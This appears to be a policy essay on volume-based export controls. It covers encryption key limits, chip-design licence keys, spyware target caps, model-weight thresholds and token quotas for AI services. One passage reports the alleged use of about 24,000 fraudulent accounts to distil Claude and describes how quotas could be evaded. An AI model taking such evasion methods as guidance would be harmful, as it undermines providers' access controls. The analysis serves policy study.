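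In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that the limit would rise from 40 to 56 bits. That was a 40% increase in key length, but it made a key 65,536 (2^16) times harder to break. The choice of unit therefore matters even more here than it does for chips.

The higher limit came with conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996). Exporters had to commit to building "key recovery" into future products, so that a third party would hold a spare key that the police could obtain with legal authority. The government would grant export permission for six months at a time and renew it only if the company met agreed milestones. After two years, 56-bit products without key recovery would lose that permission.

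Officials did not try to cap the number of copies during those two years, but they planned something close to a baseline quota for afterwards. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let exporters keep selling 56-bit products to existing customers after the two years, provided the additional quantity was not "disproportionate to the customer's embedded base", meaning what the customer already had. The rule gave no percentage, and officials would have had to rely on companies' own records. They probably never applied the limit, because in September 1998 the government announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

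By then 56 bits no longer offered much protection. In July 1998 EFF, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000 to build. A 40-bit key had been broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997, and at that speed a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a key needs one more bit every 18 months to stay equally hard to break. The 56-bit standard dated from 1977, so by 1998 it would have lost the equivalent of 14 bits.

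Foreign competitors weakened the limit too. A 1997 survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In March 1998 the American company Network Associates, which could not export its 128-bit program PGP, announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from code printed in a book. The 1996 rule required a licence to export code on a disk but not the same code on paper.

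Supporters of the controls conceded that strong foreign products existed but argued that few people used them. They had a point, because most American companies did not want to make separate versions for export and for home, so the export limit also limited the encryption that ordinary customers received. A limit on strength can slow the spread of software through mainstream products even when determined users can get something better.

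The government relented in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export products of any key length to foreign firms and individuals after a technical review, except in a few embargoed countries. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products. Exporters had to report some sales afterwards, but many retail sales were exempt.

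Programmers who posted free source code online only had to email the agency the web address or a copy, and nobody had to report later downloads. Officials still received some information about who was selling encryption and to whom, but they stopped trying to limit the spread of code that anyone could copy.

### Seats and expiring keys

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into a layout that a factory can make. The largest suppliers are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German company Siemens. Customers usually install the software on their own computers, but it will not run without a licence key. The key sets the number of seats, which is how many engineers can use the program at once, and when the licence expires.

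Officials can count software licence keys. Since December 2024, BIS has treated supplying a key as a new export of the software it unlocks, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024). A renewal may therefore need an export licence even if the original key did not, for example if BIS has since added the customer to its Entity List of organisations subject to special licence requirements (Barnes & Thornburg, *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*).

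In May 2025 BIS imposed new restrictions on exports of this software to China. Siemens received a letter dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys 2025). BIS rescinded the restrictions on 2 July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earths. Synopsys then began restoring access (Synopsys 2025), and the head of Siemens's software business announced that Chinese customers had full access again and that sales and support had resumed (Hemmelgarn 2025).

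The episode was too short to show how much a longer cut-off would have slowed Chinese chip design. If a customer's keys each lasted a year and their expiry dates were spread evenly through the year, a 34-day ban on new keys, the length of the Synopsys restrictions, would have disabled about 9% of its seats. Losing updates and technical support would have affected all the customer's engineers sooner.

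BIS could have capped the number of seats. If Chinese companies had 10,000 seats in the baseline year, a growth allowance of 10% would give them 11,000 the next year. Because old keys expire, this quota would limit the total number of seats in use, and officials could reduce that total by refusing renewals. They cannot do that with chips, which keep working after the seller's government changes its policy.

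But a seat is only a loose measure of work. A company that runs its seats around the clock instead of for eight hours a day gets three times the use from each one. A quota with a 10% annual growth allowance would take almost 12 years to grow that much. Users can also forge keys or remove the part of the program that checks them. In 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, accusing it of using counterfeit keys.

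### Simultaneous targets

Spyware companies also sell by quantity. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, secretly takes over a phone and lets a government agency read its messages or switch on its microphone. According to a price list that The New York Times reported in 2016, NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee plus $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, or $65,000 per phone. Another 100 targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each.

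A government that licenses spyware exports could require the seller to limit the number of phones a customer can monitor at once. The seller has a commercial reason to enforce such a limit in its software, because customers pay for more targets. But an agency can switch targets during the year, so with a limit of 20 at once, it could spy on 104 people a year by watching each for ten weeks. NSO's then chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said in 2021 that a typical customer had around 100 targets a year.

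A limit of this size would prevent mass surveillance with Pegasus, but an agency could still use every slot on journalists and opposition politicians. To prevent that, someone outside the agency has to know who the targets are. NSO says that its customers operate Pegasus and that it has no access to their targets' data, but it has also said that it can demand a customer's records after a complaint and shut off a customer that misuses the system.

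WhatsApp disputed NSO's account in a lawsuit over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. Citing testimony from NSO employees, it argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. In December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for the hacking. The ruling did not require NSO to monitor whom its customers targeted, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to buy a product that let a foreign company do so.

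An export agency could ask only that the software report how many slots are in use, without naming anyone, and that the customer keep a tamper-proof record that investigators would open only after a complaint. This would make the cap enforceable, but most abuses would stay hidden until a victim discovered them.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled AI models as well as chips. It required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Officials would by default refuse licences for companies based outside the United States and 18 allies. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American export rules.

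BIS sensibly set no limit on the number of copies. In Gibson Dunn's paraphrase, it warned that weights "can be sent anywhere in the world instantaneously once copied". A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. The rule instead tried to prevent the first leak by requiring allied companies to keep the weights in facilities that met certain security standards.

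Officials used training computation as a proxy for what a model could do. When BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met the threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

Developers then learned to train equally capable models with less computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the control would have missed them. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improved sixfold each year. At that rate, BIS would have had to cut the threshold by 83% a year to keep covering models of the same ability.

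Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold instead. Raising it would make sense if officials wanted to control only the best models and accepted that older ones would spread. It would not work if they wanted to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, away from foreign governments, because later models with that ability would need less training.

The rule also exempted models with published weights, as well as any closed model whose training had taken less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model. Each stronger published model could therefore raise the threshold for closed ones, much as a moving baseline rises with the market. The exemption spared American companies from needing a licence to sell something that foreigners could download free, but it also let a developer in any country loosen an American control by publishing a better model.

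BIS never enforced the control on weights and removed it in November 2026 with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 American officials previewed the government's other main programme, a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models but that officials were considering including them. Including them would let the government review a model while its developer can still withhold the weights.

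Model weights are easy to copy, but running them takes hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them just to hold its weights. A buyer with 13,000 H100s can run at most about 1,000 copies of the model at once at that size, however many files it has. A cap on chips therefore limits the use of a stolen or published model, which a cap on copies cannot do. The limit is much weaker for small models, some of which run on a laptop.

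### Selling access instead of copies

A company can also keep a program on its own computers and sell access to it. Customers of AI companies usually pay by the token (a short piece of text), while customers who rent chips pay by the hour. The provider has to measure use to bill for it, so it already has the figures a quota would require. It can stop serving a customer who reaches the limit.

American export rules traditionally did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had advised that this was outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

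The remote-access rule of November 2026, with its threshold of 12 million TPP, partly reversed that position. Holland & Knight report that it covers a data centre whose customer provides AI models to a Chinese company, so it can also affect access to finished models. But BIS measures chip capacity, not the number of tokens. The licence requirement applies to hardware sent abroad, and an American company that runs a model in Virginia exports none, so the rule probably does not limit how many tokens it can sell to a customer in China.

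Companies' own policies do more to restrict such sales. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are mostly Chinese-owned. These are bans rather than quotas, and a company can change them at any time.

It is unclear how far BIS can go without a new law. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote use, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS nevertheless claims that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. It says that exporting chips "for" a Chinese company already included sending them to a foreign data centre where that company used more than half the computing power. H.R. 8306 would count remote access towards its ceiling for China, and it would also measure hardware instead of tokens.

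Any quota on access depends on knowing who the customer is. Under the November rule, the duty to check a data centre's customers continues after the chips arrive. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts providing restricted access must get permission, and some exporters must warn it of this requirement in advance.

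Customers can evade a limit on each account by opening more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. A quota of 1,000 exchanges per customer would not have stopped an operation spread evenly across those accounts unless Anthropic had linked them.

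Anthropic said the developers were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would use 32 billion tokens, about 3% of a trillion-token quota. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. But using it doesn't count against the quota, so a small part of one year's quota might replace much of what the developer would have bought later.

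### A token quota growing by 10% a year

Suppose a government lets foreign customers buy 1 trillion tokens a year from American AI companies and raises the limit by 10% annually. In the baseline year, a model needs 1 million tokens to complete a task such as finding a serious flaw in a large program. Each year's models need half as many tokens for that task as the previous year's models.

| Year | Token quota, in billions | Tokens per task | Tasks the quota allows, in millions | Quota that would hold task growth to 10%, in billions |
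|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 500,000 | 2.2 | 550 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 250,000 | 4.8 | 303 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 125,000 | 10.6 | 166 |
| 4 | 1,464 | 62,500 | 23.4 | 92 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 31,250 | 51.5 | 50 |

If g is the growth allowance and c is the yearly improvement in tasks done per token, the number of tasks a token quota allows grows by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 + c) each year. With a 10% allowance (g = 0.1) and tasks per token doubling every year (c = 1), that factor is 2.2. Over five years, the token quota rises by 61%, while the number of tasks it allows rises more than fiftyfold. To hold the growth in tasks to 10% a year, officials would have to cut the token quota by 45% every year.

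The calculation assumes that the model could already do the task in the baseline year. If it could not, the number of tasks would jump from zero as soon as a better model arrived, and even a small quota might allow serious harm.

Officials could weight tokens by how capable the model is, much as total processing performance (TPP) weights chips by speed. But they can test a chip's speed once, whereas AI companies update their models several times a year, and a model may improve greatly at programming and hardly at all at biology. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. A quota in computing hours would avoid that problem, but customers would still get more work from each hour as models improved.

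### Monitoring and privacy

A provider can count a customer's tokens without reading the text. A person or an automated system has to examine the text to find out whether the customer is writing advertisements or planning a cyberattack. A volume quota can therefore be less intrusive than a rule about use, though providers must still identify their customers and add up each customer's usage across accounts.

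Customers may strongly resist a system that gives officials access to content, as the encryption dispute showed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held part of the key. Companies objected, and the government later suggested that private organisations hold the keys instead. By March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations had joined a coalition against compulsory key recovery and the export limits on strong encryption. Manufacturers feared that nobody would buy a product whose keys the American government could obtain.

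Law enforcement officials also argued, with reason, that encryption without a spare key could hide terrorists and drug traffickers from lawful wiretaps. But a system that lets investigators in is also a target for thieves and foreign spies. Records of what people ask an AI model raise similar problems because they can contain medical questions, legal advice or a company's unreleased designs.

The commercial cost depends on what alternatives customers have. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that the encryption policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service. That forecast is only a rough guide because it included indirect losses, such as slower growth in online business. Still, foreign customers had hundreds of alternatives. Today, a customer who dislikes an American provider's monitoring can download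 a model from a company such as DeepSeek and run it privately.

Providers can learn something from usage figures alone. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, including evidence of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands. But it began its review only after journalists had described what the storage was for.

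Officials could limit the intrusion by collecting only yearly totals for each corporate group and leaving the details with the provider, who would release them under a court order. Small customers could be exempt, since checking who is behind every $20-a-month account would be expensive and would end anonymous use. But this exemption would give large buyers a reason to pose as many small ones, so providers would still have to look for shared payment details and similar patterns of use.

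### When a volume cap makes sense

A volume cap suits software that runs only on the seller's computers and does harm in proportion to use. An AI service that searches networks for security flaws might be an example. A customer allowed 100 searches a month could protect its own systems but could not easily scan every company in a country. Searches would be a more meaningful unit to count than tokens, and the provider could reduce the allowance if each search became more thorough.

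The same service would be a poor candidate for a cap if one search were likely to reveal how to shut down a power grid. Officials would then do better to refuse risky customers or have the provider block the request. Capping a hosted model would also achieve little if the buyer could download one nearly as good. For published models, limits on chips are the only volume limits with much chance of working, and they mostly affect large-scale use.

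Expiring keys are a compromise for specialised software that customers must install themselves. They work best when the program needs frequent updates and expert support, as chip-design software does, because a customer who bypasses the key still loses both. A seat cap would limit how many engineers could use the software but could not prevent them from finishing one important design.

If officials use a cap, they should set it for a short period. A textile exporter could plan around a 6% increase for years because a shirt made in the fifth year was about as useful as one made in the first, but in the token example the same quota covers twice as much work after one year. The six-month permissions for encryption in 1996 were a burden on exporters, but a similar term would let officials reset a token quota before the next generation of models made it obsolete.
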